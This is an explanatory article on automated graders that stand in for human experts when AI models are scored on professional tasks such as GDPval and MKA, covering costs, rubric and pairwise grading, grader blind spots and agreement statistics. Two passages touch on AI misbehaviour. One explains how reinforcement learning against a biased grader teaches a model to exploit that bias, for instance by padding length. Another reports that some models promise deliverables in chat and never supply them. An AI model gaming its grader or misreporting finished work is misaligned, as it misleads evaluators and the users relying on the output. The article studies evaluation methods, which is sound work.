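# Automated graders as substitutes for expert judges of professional work

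## Why replace expert judges with an automated grader?

An automated grader is an AI model that judges work in place of a human expert. AI developers and independent testers use these graders to score other AI models on professional tasks, such as drafting a legal brief or writing a nursing care plan. In these tests, called work-sample evaluations, the model does the kind of work that professionals do for a living, and a judge decides how good it is. The file or files the model submits are called its deliverable.

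Many older AI tests need no judge. A multiple-choice exam has an answer key, and a computer can check a software repair by running the program. A care plan can't be checked this way, because two good nurses could write quite different but equally sound plans for the same patient. Only someone who knows the work can tell a sound plan from one that just looks sound. Such people are scarce and their time is expensive, which is why automated graders exist.

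The central case is GDPval, a work-sample evaluation that OpenAI released in September 2025. Human experts gave the official verdicts, and OpenAI also built an automated grader to predict them.

### One task, from request to verdict

OpenAI's announcement, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), includes one task in full. Whoever does the task takes the role of a manufacturing engineer at a plant that builds cable-spooling trucks for underground mines. In the final test, workers wind a big spool of cable onto the truck and back off again, twice. The job takes two people because one has to position the spool and keep turning it while the other connects the cable and runs the test unit. It is also risky and clutters the work area. The manager wants a jig to hold the spool so that one person can run the test.

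The request comes with a PDF that gives the size of the cable drum, some design information and instructions on how to structure the answer. The engineer has to model the jig in 3D software, build a presentation around it, and hand in a single PDF with snapshots of the design. Stress calculations and cost-benefit analysis are left for later tasks.

The professional who wrote the task also solved it, producing the human deliverable. A model then receives the same request and reference file and produces its own PDF. In a pairwise comparison, an expert grader with experience in the occupation sees the request, the reference file and the two unlabeled PDFs. The grader rates the AI deliverable as better than, as good as, or worse than the human one, and writes down the reasons. These reasons can be enthusiastic. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2*, the launch post for a later model, one judge calls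 a deliverable "an exciting and noticeable leap in output quality".

Judging the jig properly would take time, because a grader would have to check the design against the drum's dimensions, picture one worker loading the spool, and see whether the drawings are legible and the document follows the instructions.

A model's win rate is the share of comparisons that its deliverables win. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks, explains that the public GDPval leaderboard shows one figure for wins alone and another for wins plus ties, and the two are easy to confuse.

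### How OpenAI built the test

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations. They started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product, then picked the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each sector. These include software developers, lawyers, pharmacists and concierges. The headline results come from the gold subset, the 220 tasks (five per occupation) that OpenAI released publicly.

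The people who created the tasks had at least four years of experience in their occupation, and 14 on average. OpenAI accepted roughly one applicant in ten. Each task went through about five human reviews before it was added to the set.

OpenAI puts the average task at 7 hours of expert work, but that figure is less certain than it looks. In the ICLR 2026 version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues use an average of 404 minutes (about 6.7 hours) for the gold subset to calculate costs, while their summary statistics for the same subset give a mean of 9.49 hours and a median of 5. The task writers estimated the times themselves, and other experts checked the estimates, which range from half an hour to 100 hours. Seven hours is therefore a reasonable average for the whole set, but it is a poor estimate of how long any one task takes.

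The blinding was also imperfect. The researchers removed model names from the files but left style and content unchanged, so some experts may have guessed which deliverable came from a machine. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

### What the experts cost

Experts disagree with one another, and a model given the same request twice produces two different deliverables. A single comparison per task would therefore be a noisy measure. Patwardhan and colleagues had each model attempt each task three times and gave every attempt to three graders:

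220 tasks × 3 samples × 3 graders = 1,980 comparisons per model

The first results covered seven models and required 13,860 comparisons, an average of 1,980 per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model takes about 2,000 hours of expert time, close to a full working year for one person. Grading a single model on all 1,320 tasks in the same way would take 11,880 comparisons.

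The best guide to the cost of expert grading is the paper's estimate for a single review. The first time an expert graded a given task, the review took 109 minutes on average, worth $86 at the median wage for the occupation. At that rate, the 1,980 reviews for each model would take about 3,600 hours and cost about $170,000, or about $1.2 million for all seven models.

These totals are rough. Multiplying the time for a first review by 1,980 probably overstates the hours, because experts could rank two or more deliverables in one sitting, and someone who has already read the request and the reference files should get through the next deliverable faster. On the other hand, Patwardhan and colleagues note that median wages likely understate the market rate for people this experienced. The order of magnitude is still reliable enough to say that expert grading would take a few thousand hours at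 most and cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars for each model.

Expert grading also has to be paid for again with every new model, since each one needs its own round. Claude Opus 4.1 led the original comparison, with 47.6% of its deliverables winning or tying. In Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' *GDPval* poster (2026), the top model had reached roughly 74% on the same measure.

By the paper's ratios, GPT-5 completed a task 90 times faster and 474 times more cheaply than a human expert, which works out to four and a half minutes and 76 cents. Having an expert review the result once costs over a hundred times as much as producing it with GPT-5.

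Transformer, a publication that covers AI, calls expert grading "prohibitively expensive for anyone without OpenAI-sized piles of cash" in its article *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. Researchers at RAND, a US policy research institute, likewise identify the cost and slowness of expert grading as the constraint on evaluating language models at scale. They also find bias, low robustness and poor alignment with expert judgment in the existing substitutes, particularly in specialised scientific and safety-critical fields.

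### Three kinds of automated grader

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to grade work by making pairwise comparisons in the style of the industry experts. Such a grader learns to predict the experts' verdicts directly, including whatever weight they give to style and layout, even if nobody has written it down. It needs a stock of expert verdicts to learn from, so the expense of expert grading still applies to the first models, but not to later ones.

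A prompted grader needs no extra training. The tester gives a general-purpose model the request, the reference files and the competing deliverables, and asks which deliverable is best. Patwardhan and colleagues also did this in a side experiment, where GPT-5 compared four submissions for one task and picked the best. GDPval-AA, a public ranking of AI models on GDPval tasks, uses only automated comparisons. Anyone with access to a capable model can set up a prompted grader in an afternoon, but nothing in the way it is built makes it agree with experts, so someone has to measure the agreement afterwards.

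The remaining kind checks a deliverable against a rubric, a written list of criteria that the work either meets or fails. EvalScope's *GDPval*, the documentation for an open-source testing toolkit, includes parts of a rubric for a task in which an auditor must test the accuracy of a company's reported financial-crime risk figures and return a workbook with a selected sample and the calculation of its size. The file earns two points if it is an Excel workbook named "Sample", two more if it contains a worksheet named "Sample Size Calculation", and five for "overall formatting and style".

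A model can check a file name as reliably as any auditor, but awarding the five points for formatting takes the open-ended judgment that the rubric was meant to replace. Rubrics still save expert time, because an expert writes the list once and it can then be used to grade every model that attempts the task. However, a rubric covers only what its writer foresaw. A model may earn nothing for a clever solution that the writer didn't anticipate, or for avoiding a serious mistake that the writer didn't think to list.

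Real graders combine these designs. OpenAI's trained grader imitates experts' choices, but it also receives an expert-written rubric along with the two deliverables.

### How reliable a grader must be depends on its use

Suppose that a model's score from an automated grader is

*s* = *q* + *b* + *e*

where *q* is the score that experts would have given on average, *b* is the grader's systematic bias for or against that model's work, and *e* is chance error. More grading shrinks *e*. No amount of it shrinks *b*. What a tester needs from *b* differs with the purpose.

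Publishing a score makes a claim about *q* itself, for instance that a model matches professionals in half of its tasks, so any bias in the score is an error in the claim. Inspect Evals' *GDPval*, part of an open-source library of AI tests, reports a run of GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting. OpenAI's automated grader compared each deliverable with the human solution three times and gave an average score of 47.3%, plus or minus 6.2 points. OpenAI's official leaderboard had the model at 31.9% on wins alone and 34.6% with ties. The automated score is more than 12 points higher than either figure, and would have tied GPT-5 at this setting with Claude Opus 4.1, the winner of the original expert comparison.

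The grader may not have caused all of that gap. The maintainers gave GPT-5 somewhat different tools from the ones OpenAI had used, so the deliverables themselves may have been better. But the 6.2-point margin of error doesn't account for bias either way, because it comes from resampling the automated grades and reflects only their scatter.

A grader's bias matters less when a developer is choosing between two versions of a model. The developer cares about the difference in *q*, and a bias that both versions share cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. But the developer needs many comparisons, because the differences are small. Raising the reasoning effort improved OpenAI's o3 model by up to 4.3 percentage points on GDPval and GPT-5 by 6.1. With a single comparison for each of 220 tasks, the margin of error from chance alone is about 6.6 points either side of a win rate near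 50%. A team that tries a new version every few days cannot buy 1,980 expert comparisons each time, but an automated grader can make that many overnight.

A grader's bias cancels out of a comparison between two versions of a model only if it affects both equally. If the grader overrates long documents and the new version writes longer ones, the developer may mistake added length for added quality. As a sensible safeguard, OpenAI's own experiment used human experts to measure the gain. The team prompted GPT-5 to check its files for errors and had a prompted GPT-5 grader pick the best of four attempts. The experts then judged the selected work, and the win rate rose by 5 points.

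Supplying a training reward is the most demanding use of an automated grader. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many deliverables, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Using experts would be impractical at this volume: 100,000 verdicts (an illustrative figure) would cost $8.6 million at $86 each and take 87 working years. Bias also does the most harm here, because training raises *q* + *b*, regardless of which of the two increases. If the grader favours length, and longer documents are easier to produce than better ones, the model will learn to write longer documents. The grader also has to stay accurate on deliverables unlike any that experts have compared, because training will push the model towards those that the grader overrates. OpenAI trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to do better on GDPval and reported that performance improved,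 but did not disclose what it used as the reward.

OpenAI makes only modest claims for its grader. By OpenAI's measure, the grader agrees with experts 66% of the time, while experts agree with each other 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues cite expense as the reason for releasing it, but they still recommend comparison by human experts and "do not consider it a full substitute" for them. OpenAI states more bluntly in its announcement that the grader is still less reliable than experts and that it therefore does not replace them with it.

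For a while, outside developers could send their models' deliverables to OpenAI for automated grading, but according to EvalScope, OpenAI no longer accepts such requests. Anyone who wants to score a new model on GDPval must now recruit experts or build their own grader, though the rubrics and human deliverables for the gold subset remain public.

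## How does an automated grader examine a piece of work?

Language models take in text and images, but professionals hand in spreadsheets, slide decks, 3D designs and sound recordings. Before a model can grade one of these files, other software has to open it and turn its contents into text or images. If a chart or formula gets lost at this step, it can't affect the grade.

### What OpenAI's grader receives and returns

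OpenAI's grader for GDPval receives the request, the reference files, the task's rubric and two deliverables, one from the model under test and one from the human professional. It has to pick the better deliverable. Patwardhan and colleagues record the verdict as 1 if the grader picks the model's work, 0 if it picks the human's, and 0.5 for a tie.

OpenAI built the grader on GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, which lets the model reason at length before it answers. The grader works in a container, a sealed-off computing environment where it can write and run Python programs. It has more than a hundred Python packages, including some that open Word documents, Excel workbooks, slide decks and PDFs, turn pages into images, or read the text in a scan. For the cable-spool jig, the grader could use them to extract the written explanation from each PDF and view the drawings as images.

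Experts trained in rubric writing drafted the rubrics, and another expert from the task writer's occupation reviewed each one. A prompted model then suggested refinements, and an expert rubric writer checked every revision. Patwardhan and colleagues give no rule for turning rubric points into a verdict, so one deliverable could presumably meet more of the criteria than the other and still lose the comparison.

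### What OpenAI has disclosed about the training

OpenAI has published very little about how it trained the grader. Patwardhan and colleagues do not say how many expert verdicts the grader was trained on, which training method they used, or what instructions the grader gets with each task.

Most importantly, OpenAI does not disclose whether the training verdicts came from the 220 tasks in the gold subset, which it used to measure the grader's agreement with experts. If they did, the grader may have learned what experts liked about these particular deliverables, and it would probably agree with experts less often on new tasks.

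Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the training changed GPT-5, because the company has not compared the trained grader with an ordinary GPT-5 given the same files and rubric. The description that Inspect Evals published with its results mentions only GPT-5 "with a variety of tools to analyze the deliverables", not the training.

### Where the grader is blind

OpenAI marked 12 of the 220 gold-subset tasks, or 5.5%, as ungradable. The grader runs in a container without internet access, so it can't judge a task that requires finding and downloading music from the web. It also runs only Python, so it can't test the code for three software development tasks, which needs other languages and outside downloads. The grader can therefore judge at most two of the five tasks for software developers, who earn the third-highest total wages of the 44 occupations.

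The grader also has only limited means of transcribing speech and handles other sounds poorly, so it can't judge a music mix well.

For most common fonts, the container has a substitute with the same character widths, such as Liberation Sans for Arial, so lines break where they should. But some human deliverables use fonts that the container lacks, and those files look different to the grader than they would on a computer that has the fonts.

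Display errors in the grader's container probably count against professionals' work more than against the work of OpenAI's own models. The models had the same packages as the container when they made their deliverables, so their files are likely to display properly. A professional's slide deck may appear with shifted text or a title that spills out of its box.

The container may also hide faults in the model's work. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained black squares until OpenAI added a prompt that, among other things, banned a special hyphen because it "will render poorly on some people's computers". An expert could have seen such a defect on screen while the grader's software displayed the page correctly. Both effects would raise the model's automated score above what experts would give, though OpenAI does not report by how much.

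These limits still apply to the 208 tasks that remain after 12 are left out. An expert can look up a regulation cited in a compliance memo, but a grader without internet access has to rely on the reference files and what GPT-5 learned in training.

### How an outside team used it

In October 2025 the maintainers of Inspect Evals, a test library that the UK's AI Security Institute helped to create, sent OpenAI a full set of deliverables. They ran GPT-5 at low reasoning effort in their own container, where they tried to install the packages on OpenAI's list. They had to drop two and replace a third because no ready-built versions existed for their system.

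Their program collected the finished files in a folder and uploaded them to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing datasets and models. The team then filled in a form on OpenAI's website, and OpenAI ran the grader, which gave GPT-5 its 47.3% average.

OpenAI's grading service returned grades for 219 of the 220 tasks. The other task failed because its grading request had not finished after an hour. This is odd because OpenAI had marked 12 tasks as ungradable. If that list had not changed, the service must have graded at least 11 of them anyway and included them in the average.

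Those doubtful tasks can't have moved GPT-5's automated average by more than about three points. Its average on the remaining tasks would be about 44% if it won all the doubtful ones and about 50% if it won none. The score from the experts' verdicts is about 14 points below the automated average, if that average counts a tie as half a win, as the scoring scale implies. On that basis, the matching figure from OpenAI's leaderboard is about 33%, midway between GPT-5's scores with and without ties.

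OpenAI still advertised the grading service on Patwardhan and colleagues' 2026 conference poster. Neither the poster nor the final version of the paper describes a newer grader.

Other teams have graded GDPval work with their own tools, and their choice of tasks often depends on those tools. *Verify by Doing* (2026) covers only the 133 tasks that its text and document tools can handle. GPT-5.6-sol grades the deliverables against OpenAI's public rubrics, with access to the experts' files. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) also reports rubric scores for 201 tasks, leaving out 19 that involve media such as audio and video.

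In *BRIDGE* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro rated GDPval deliverables from 1 to 5 without access to the human versions, and a 4 or higher counted as a success. The paper describes the result as at best a proxy for experts' pairwise preferences. These teams' "GDPval" scores cover different tasks and measure different things, and none is a win rate against professionals.

### How Google DeepMind's grader works

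In *MKA*, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark of 200 professional tasks that depend on visual material such as blueprints, X-rays and maps. In 88% of these tasks, the model has to submit at least one file. The researchers also released ten separate example tasks to the public. In one, a workforce planning analyst has to use two flow charts to trace how staff on leave moved between 15 departments, and then produce a branded two-sheet workbook that ranks the departments.

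The grader judges each deliverable against a rubric. An average MKA rubric has 71 criteria, and the expert who wrote the task gives each one a weight from 1 to 5. The deliverable's score is the weight of the criteria it passes divided by the total weight:

score = (sum of the weights of the criteria passed) ÷ (sum of all the weights)

Singh and colleagues use GPT-6 Luna as the grader. They picked an OpenAI model so that the grader would not favour Google's Gemini, one of the models under test. Unlike OpenAI, they publish the grader's full instructions, so readers can follow its work from start to finish.

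1. The testing software places the submitted files and the model's final chat message in a fresh container without web access. It gives the grader the original request and the rubric.
2. The grader usually begins by looking. It converts Office documents to PDF with LibreOffice, a free office suite, turns the pages into images and views them one at a time.
3. For a workbook, it also exports each sheet as plain comma-separated values, because a wide table can run off the edge of a page image. The export also gives exact values where the page shows rounded ones.
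4. It runs code to inspect whatever the pages don't show, such as formulas, heading styles or the precise number of slides.
5. For each criterion, it writes a justification, then decides on a pass or a fail and lists the files it used. The software accepts the verdicts only when every criterion has one.

Many of the instructions warn the grader about software quirks that can make content seem to be missing. A common Python tool for reading Word files skips the text inside tables when it lists a document's paragraphs, so the grader might fail a report for omitting a figure that is in a table. Word files also don't store a page count, and LibreOffice sometimes needs slightly more pages than Word for the same text, so Singh and colleagues have the grader pass a Word document that exceeds its page limit by exactly one page.

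The grader is not allowed to treat the chat message as a file. This matters because models sometimes promise deliverables and then fail to provide them. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Gemini and Grok often did this when they analysed why models lost on GDPval.

Eight MKA tasks ask for an interactive web page, and the grader sometimes wrongly failed interactive work because it read the code without running it. In the team's own study, the grader's verdicts matched those of experts on 96.2% of the criteria overall.

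### Grading without the input files

OpenAI's grader receives the reference files that the model worked from, but MKA's grader does not. For the workforce task, it would not have the two flow charts. Its rubric therefore has to contain the answers, so each criterion states the expected value, the allowed margin or the property to look for.

The rubric makes grading much easier because the grader only has to check whether the workbook names the right departments. Without the rubric, the grader would have to interpret the charts itself and could make the same mistakes as the model it was grading. An MKA task has seven input files on average and up to 45, many of them hard to read even for the strongest models.

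The grader depends entirely on the rubric. If the expert who wrote the rubric misread a chart, every model that read it correctly loses points. If a model adds an invented statistic that no criterion covers, the grader has no source to check it against. Singh and colleagues reduce the first risk by having a second expert from the same profession review each task, and nearly every criterion has a written justification that cites the source of the answer.

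### Why the grader needs both text and pictures

Suppose a sales manager asks a model for a workbook with this month's commissions for twelve salespeople. The amounts are in cells B2 to B13 and add up to $120,000. The model submits a neat sheet with a chart and a bold total at the bottom. But the formula for the total is =SUM(B2:B12), which leaves out the last person's $8,000, so the sheet shows $112,000.

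An Excel file stores the contents of its cells separately from the instructions for drawing the page. Software that extracts the text gets the names and amounts, but it doesn't draw the chart or show whether the labels fit. A page image shows the chart and the layout, but it shows each formula's result instead of the formula, so $112,000 looks the same whether it comes from a correct sum, a faulty sum or a typed number. The table shows which faults a grader could find in each view.

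| Fault in the workbook | Extracted cell values | Page image | Formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total leaves out the last person's $8,000 | Only by adding up the column | Only by adding up the column | Yes |
| The formula is the same, but the last person earned nothing this month | No | No | Yes |
| The total is a typed number that won't update | No | No | Yes |
| The chart's labels overlap | No | Yes | No |

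The second fault is the hardest to catch because the total is correct this month. Even a grader that adds up the column finds nothing wrong. The error appears only when the manager reuses the workbook and the last person earns a commission.

A grader can also wrongly conclude that a total is missing from a spreadsheet. When Excel saves a workbook, it stores each formula with its latest result. A workbook that a model creates with Python often has no stored results, so a program that reads the total may get nothing back, and LibreOffice may leave the cell blank on the page. Singh and colleagues tell the grader to read the formula or calculate the value itself before deciding that the total is missing.

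Some benchmarks avoid these problems by not opening the submitted files. In *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a model works with a single workbook or data file, and the grader judges only the model's final written answer. This tests whether the model understood the data. If the model's answer gave the correct $120,000, the faulty formula in a file it had created would not lower its score.

### One wrong formula, two kinds of verdict

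A rubric grader checks the commission workbook one criterion at a time. If a criterion requires a total of $120,000, the workbook fails it, and the developer can see from the justification exactly what went wrong. If the rubric requires only a row with the total, the workbook passes. To catch the fault that doesn't show this month, the rubric writer would have to require a formula that covers all twelve people.

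Even when the grader catches the error, the penalty may be small. In an MKA task of average size, the criteria's weights add up to about 187. A single criterion with the maximum weight of 5 is worth 2.7% of the score, so a workbook with the wrong total could still earn more than 97%. It might lose more in practice, because about 30% of MKA's criteria depend on an earlier one. The grader judges each criterion separately, so a workbook can lose points on several criteria for a single early mistake.

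A pairwise grader would compare the workbook with the one a human professional made. Suppose the human's sheet is plain but has the correct total. A careful grader would see that the totals differ, find the faulty formula and choose the human's sheet. One error can decide the whole comparison even if nobody listed it in advance, as it might for a manager who has to pay the commissions.

However, the verdict is just a 0, so the developer can't tell whether the formula or the colours caused it. A grader that looked only at the pages could easily choose the good-looking sheet. The result also depends on the human's work. If the human had made the same mistake, the model could win with a total that is $8,000 short.

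OpenAI's grader can use both approaches because it has the rubric and the rival deliverable. A rubric that states the correct total would help the grader find the error, which it could then treat as decisive. Without the grader's instructions, it is hard to know whether it does this.

Two experiments suggest that appearance affects pairwise and rubric verdicts differently. In one, OpenAI prompted GPT-5 to check its own files, and the share of runs in which it looked at them as images rose from 15% to 97%. The share of its PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, alongside the 5-point gain in experts' pairwise comparisons.

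Singh and colleagues did roughly the reverse. They took the image-viewing tool away from Gemini 4 Carbon, had it do GDPval tasks, and graded the results against the public rubrics. Carbon scored 88.1% with the tool and 88.2% without it. They conclude that the essential information in GDPval's input files is in text and spreadsheets, which a model can read with code. That is plausible, but the rubrics may also give so little weight to appearance that a model loses few points by not checking how its pages look.

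The experiments don't settle the question, because they used different models and OpenAI's prompt changed several things at once. A direct test would be to have experts compare Carbon's deliverables made with and without the tool.

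## What does 66% agreement with experts mean?

OpenAI's 66% figure measures how closely the grader agrees with individual experts, who often contradict one another. It doesn't show how often the grader is right, because nobody knows the right verdicts. The figure also depends heavily on how often the model under test wins.

### How OpenAI calculates agreement

Experts' verdicts use the same scale as the grader's: 1 for the model's work, 0 for the human's and 0.5 for a tie. If *H* is the expert's score and *A* is the automated grader's, Patwardhan and colleagues define

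agreement = E[1 − |*H* − *A*|]

The bars mean the absolute difference between the two scores, and E is the average over all available pairs of verdicts. Identical verdicts count as 1, opposite verdicts as 0, and a tie paired with a win or loss as 0.5. For inter-rater agreement, a second expert's score replaces *A*.

Suppose three experts score a deliverable 0, 0 and 1. A grader that answers 0 matches two of them, so its agreement with the experts is 67%. The experts form three pairs and only one pair matches, so their agreement with each other is 33%. If the experts instead score it 0, 0.5 and 1, a grader that answers 0.5, a tie, has agreement of 0.5, 1 and 0.5 with them, which averages 67%. Agreement within the three pairs of experts is 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which averages 33%.

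OpenAI ran its grader over the deliverables three times, leaving out the 12 ungradable tasks and any run that ended in a system error. On average the grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Both rates were highest for the least capable models. The grader came closest to the experts' rate of agreement with each other when grading work by models from other companies, and did worse on capable OpenAI models.

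OpenAI also took a sample of the deliverables with which GPT-5 had lost and showed them to new experts from the same occupations. In the ICLR version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues report that the new experts preferred GPT-5's work to the human's in 23% of their ratings. That is about what we would expect if experts agree 70.8% of the time. Leaving ties aside, two experts give opposite verdicts on 29.2% of deliverables, and in half of those cases (14.6% of all deliverables) the first expert chose the human's work. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so a second expert should overturn 14.6 ÷ 61, or 24%, of its losses.

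### What a grader with no skill would score

The table gives the agreement rates of five graders that never open a file, for a model that wins 20% of its comparisons with professionals, ties 5% and loses 75%.

| The grader's method | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Always answer "the human wins" | 77.5% |
| Answer at random, with 20% wins, 5% ties and 75% losses | 65.3% |
| Always answer "tie" | 52.5% |
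| Toss a coin between the two deliverables | 50% |
| Always answer "the model wins" | 22.5% |

The first grader is right about all the losses (75%) and half right about the ties (2.5%), so it scores 77.5%. That is almost 12 points higher than OpenAI's trained grader, and also higher than the experts' score.

The models in OpenAI's comparison were stronger than this one on average, but not enough to remove the problem. Patwardhan and colleagues give win rates of 12.5% for GPT-4o, 29.1% for o4-mini, 35.2% for o3 and 39.0% for GPT-5, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 47.6% counting ties. It is unclear whether the first four figures also include ties. The paper defines them as wins alone, but they nearly match the figures in TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*, which come from the same OpenAI chart as Claude's 47.6%. Including ties would make little difference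 if they were as rare for the other models as for GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, where they made up less than 3% of verdicts.

On that assumption, always answering "the human wins" would have agreed with experts on roughly 67% to 69% of verdicts across these five models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 scored below GPT-5, so adding them would lower the result by two points at most. Always giving that answer would therefore have done about as well as OpenAI's trained grader, and perhaps better. The comparison is approximate because OpenAI does not publish the exact mix of deliverables behind the grader's 65.7% agreement rate.

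The trained grader can still be useful, because the agreement rate can rank a useless grader above a useful one. The one-line program would give every model a win rate of zero, so it couldn't distinguish GPT-4o from Claude. A useful grader has to pick the model's work some of the time, and each wrong pick lowers its agreement rate.

The same arithmetic helps explain why agreement is highest for weak models. Patwardhan and colleagues give two reasons: experts can more easily tell a weak model's work from a professional's, and they seldom prefer it. The second reason would raise agreement even if the graders exercised no judgment. If two graders gave verdicts at random, but each picked GPT-4o's work 12.5% of the time, they would agree on 78% of deliverables. If they picked GPT-5's work 39% of the time, they would agree on 52%.

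Agreement should therefore fall as models approach a win rate of 50% and rise again once they pass it, even if the grader never changes. Some models have already passed it. The top model on the 2026 conference poster by Patwardhan and colleagues wins or ties about 74% of the time. The best constant answer for that model is "the model wins", which would agree with experts about 72% of the time if ties are still rare.

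### Correcting for chance

Statisticians have long had a remedy for this. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two graders achieve:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the grader's verdicts would match if each were compared with an expert's verdict on a different, randomly chosen deliverable. A grader that agrees with experts no more often than that gets a kappa of 0, and one that always agrees gets 1. The one-line program gets a kappa of 0 no matter how weak the model is.

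Patwardhan and colleagues say that kappa and a similar statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, are "less directly applicable" because their graders' scores are ordinal, meaning that 0, 0.5 and 1 come in an order. This is a weak reason, because both statistics have versions for ordinal scores. The simplest form of kappa does ignore order, so it would count one grader's tie and another's win as a complete disagreement. But weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With linear weights on a three-point scale, the credit is 1, 0.5 or 0, exactly as in OpenAI's formula, so OpenAI could have put its agreement rate straight into the equation above. The ordinal version of Krippendorff's alpha can also handle several graders per item and missing verdicts.

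Other researchers use these versions routinely. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tests a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy. People and a GPT-5.4 judge both scored its answers 0, 1 or 2. On sticking to the source text, the judge averaged 1.667 and the humans 1.632, but the linear-weighted kappa was only 0.400. On correctness, the kappa was 0.144. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, uses ordinal alpha for both its human annotators and its AI judges. Singh and colleagues adopted OpenAI's formula for MKA but added a correction for chance. Chance alone would produce 57.6% agreement, so their grader's 96.2% agreement with experts becomes a kappa of 0.911.

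Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can only be estimated for GDPval. If experts and the grader each prefer the model's work 33% of the time and never call a tie, chance agreement is about 56%. Kappa is then 0.34 between two experts and 0.22 between the grader and an expert. The grader therefore reaches about two-thirds of the experts' level by kappa, compared with 93% by raw agreement.

A better objection to kappa than OpenAI's is that when nearly every item gets the same rating, chance agreement is close to 1 and a handful of verdicts can change kappa a lot. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated an AI model's summaries of court decisions and gave most of them the same high marks. The paper treats kappa as uninformative on its own in this situation and relies on Gwet's AC2, another chance-corrected measure, which stayed at 0.93 or above. GPT-4o's many losses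 on GDPval could cause a mild form of the same problem, which is a reason to publish kappa beside the raw figure rather than leave it out. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a study of 21 AI judges and about 541,000 of their judgments, recommends chance correction by default because raw agreement overstated the judges' skill by tens of percentage points.

### Inter-rater agreement is not a ceiling

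Patwardhan and colleagues describe their grader as "only 5% below" the experts' agreement with each other, and Singh and colleagues call the equivalent figure for MKA a ceiling. A grader at 66% could still gain more than five points, because two experts who disagree may both be noisy, and a grader can be more consistent than either.

In the example of the experts who scored a deliverable 0, 0 and 1, the grader agreed with them twice as often as they agreed with each other. More generally, a grader that gives the middle of three experts' scores is, on average, exactly half as far from them as they are from one another. GDPval's experts are 29.2 points apart on average, so the highest possible agreement with them is 100 − 14.6 = 85.4%. A real grader could reach that only by luck, because it has no access to those three experts' scores.

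A simple model gives a more realistic limit. Assume that there are no ties, that every comparison has one right verdict, and that each expert finds it with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.71, so *p* ≈ 0.82

The grader finds the right verdict with probability *g*, and agrees with an expert when both are right or both are wrong:

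*pg* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*) = 0.66, so *g* ≈ 0.75

Each expert would be right about 82% of the time and the grader about 75%. A grader that gained five points, going from 66% to 71% agreement, would only be as accurate as one expert. A perfect grader, with *g* = 1, would agree with an expert whenever the expert was right, which is 82% of the time, so the grader would have 16 points of agreement left to gain.

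The assumption of independent errors is doubtful. Two experts may overlook the same faulty formula, and a grader trained on experts' verdicts may learn to overlook it too. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, derive limits on accuracy from weaker assumptions. If one expert being right never makes another less likely to be right, the experts' average accuracy is at most about the square root of their rate of agreement with each other, which here gives 84%. The grader's accuracy is at least its rate of agreement with the experts, 66%, provided that when an expert is wrong, the grader repeats the mistake at most half the time. The method certifies a model as better than people only when the model's lower limit exceeds the people's upper limit. GDPval's grader falls well short of that, although Xu and colleagues found that some models for sentiment analysis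 and other language tasks had probably reached it.

In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (2022), Richie, Grover and Tsui used a simulation to test whether annotators' agreement with each other limits a model's agreement with them. Two simulated annotators sorted items into two classes with a good deal of randomness, and a statistical model learned from 1,000 of their labels. On new items, the annotators' kappa with each other averaged 0.16, while the model's kappa with them averaged about 0.35. The model did better because it always chose the likelier class, whereas each annotator sometimes chose the other one by chance. It still did better when the annotators applied different standards, as long as it had most of the information they used. An automated grader doesn't always have that information, and one that can't hear a music mix won't agree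 with experts more than they agree with each other. Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found 20 real systems, in six papers, that beat their annotators' agreement.

A fairer comparison would remove one expert at a time and check whether the grader or the removed expert agrees more closely with the others. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, uses this kind of test. Its AI judge's average score was within 0.01 points of the human reviewers' average. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as judges, each qualified to replace only two of the five reviewers, and passing required three. Five reviewers are too few for a firm conclusion, but a close match on the average was clearly not enough to pass the test.

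GDPval's results show that experts can't have the same error rate on every comparison, as the simple model assumes. If they erred 18% of the time regardless of the work, an AI model whose work was always worse would still win about 18% of its comparisons. GPT-4o won only 12.5%. Experts must make fewer errors when one deliverable is plainly worse and more when the two are close, so 82% accuracy is at best an average over easy and hard cases.

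### When experts differ in taste

Some comparisons may have no right verdict. One nursing director might want a two-page care plan that staff will read during a shift, while another might want every contingency written down. They would choose different deliverables, and neither would be wrong.

Suppose that all experts agree on 42% of comparisons and split evenly on the other 58% because their tastes differ. Two experts picked at random would then agree 42% + 29% = 71% of the time, the same rate as on GDPval. No grader can agree with more than half of the experts on the divided comparisons, so the best possible grader also reaches 71%. In this case, inter-rater agreement is the ceiling on a grader's agreement with experts.

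On this account, OpenAI's grader would get 29 of its 66 percentage points of agreement from the divided comparisons, whatever it answered. The other 37 would come from the 42% of comparisons that have a clear winner, so it would be right on 88% of those. The same two published figures therefore fit both a grader that is wrong a quarter of the time and one that is wrong on only 12% of the comparisons with a clear winner.

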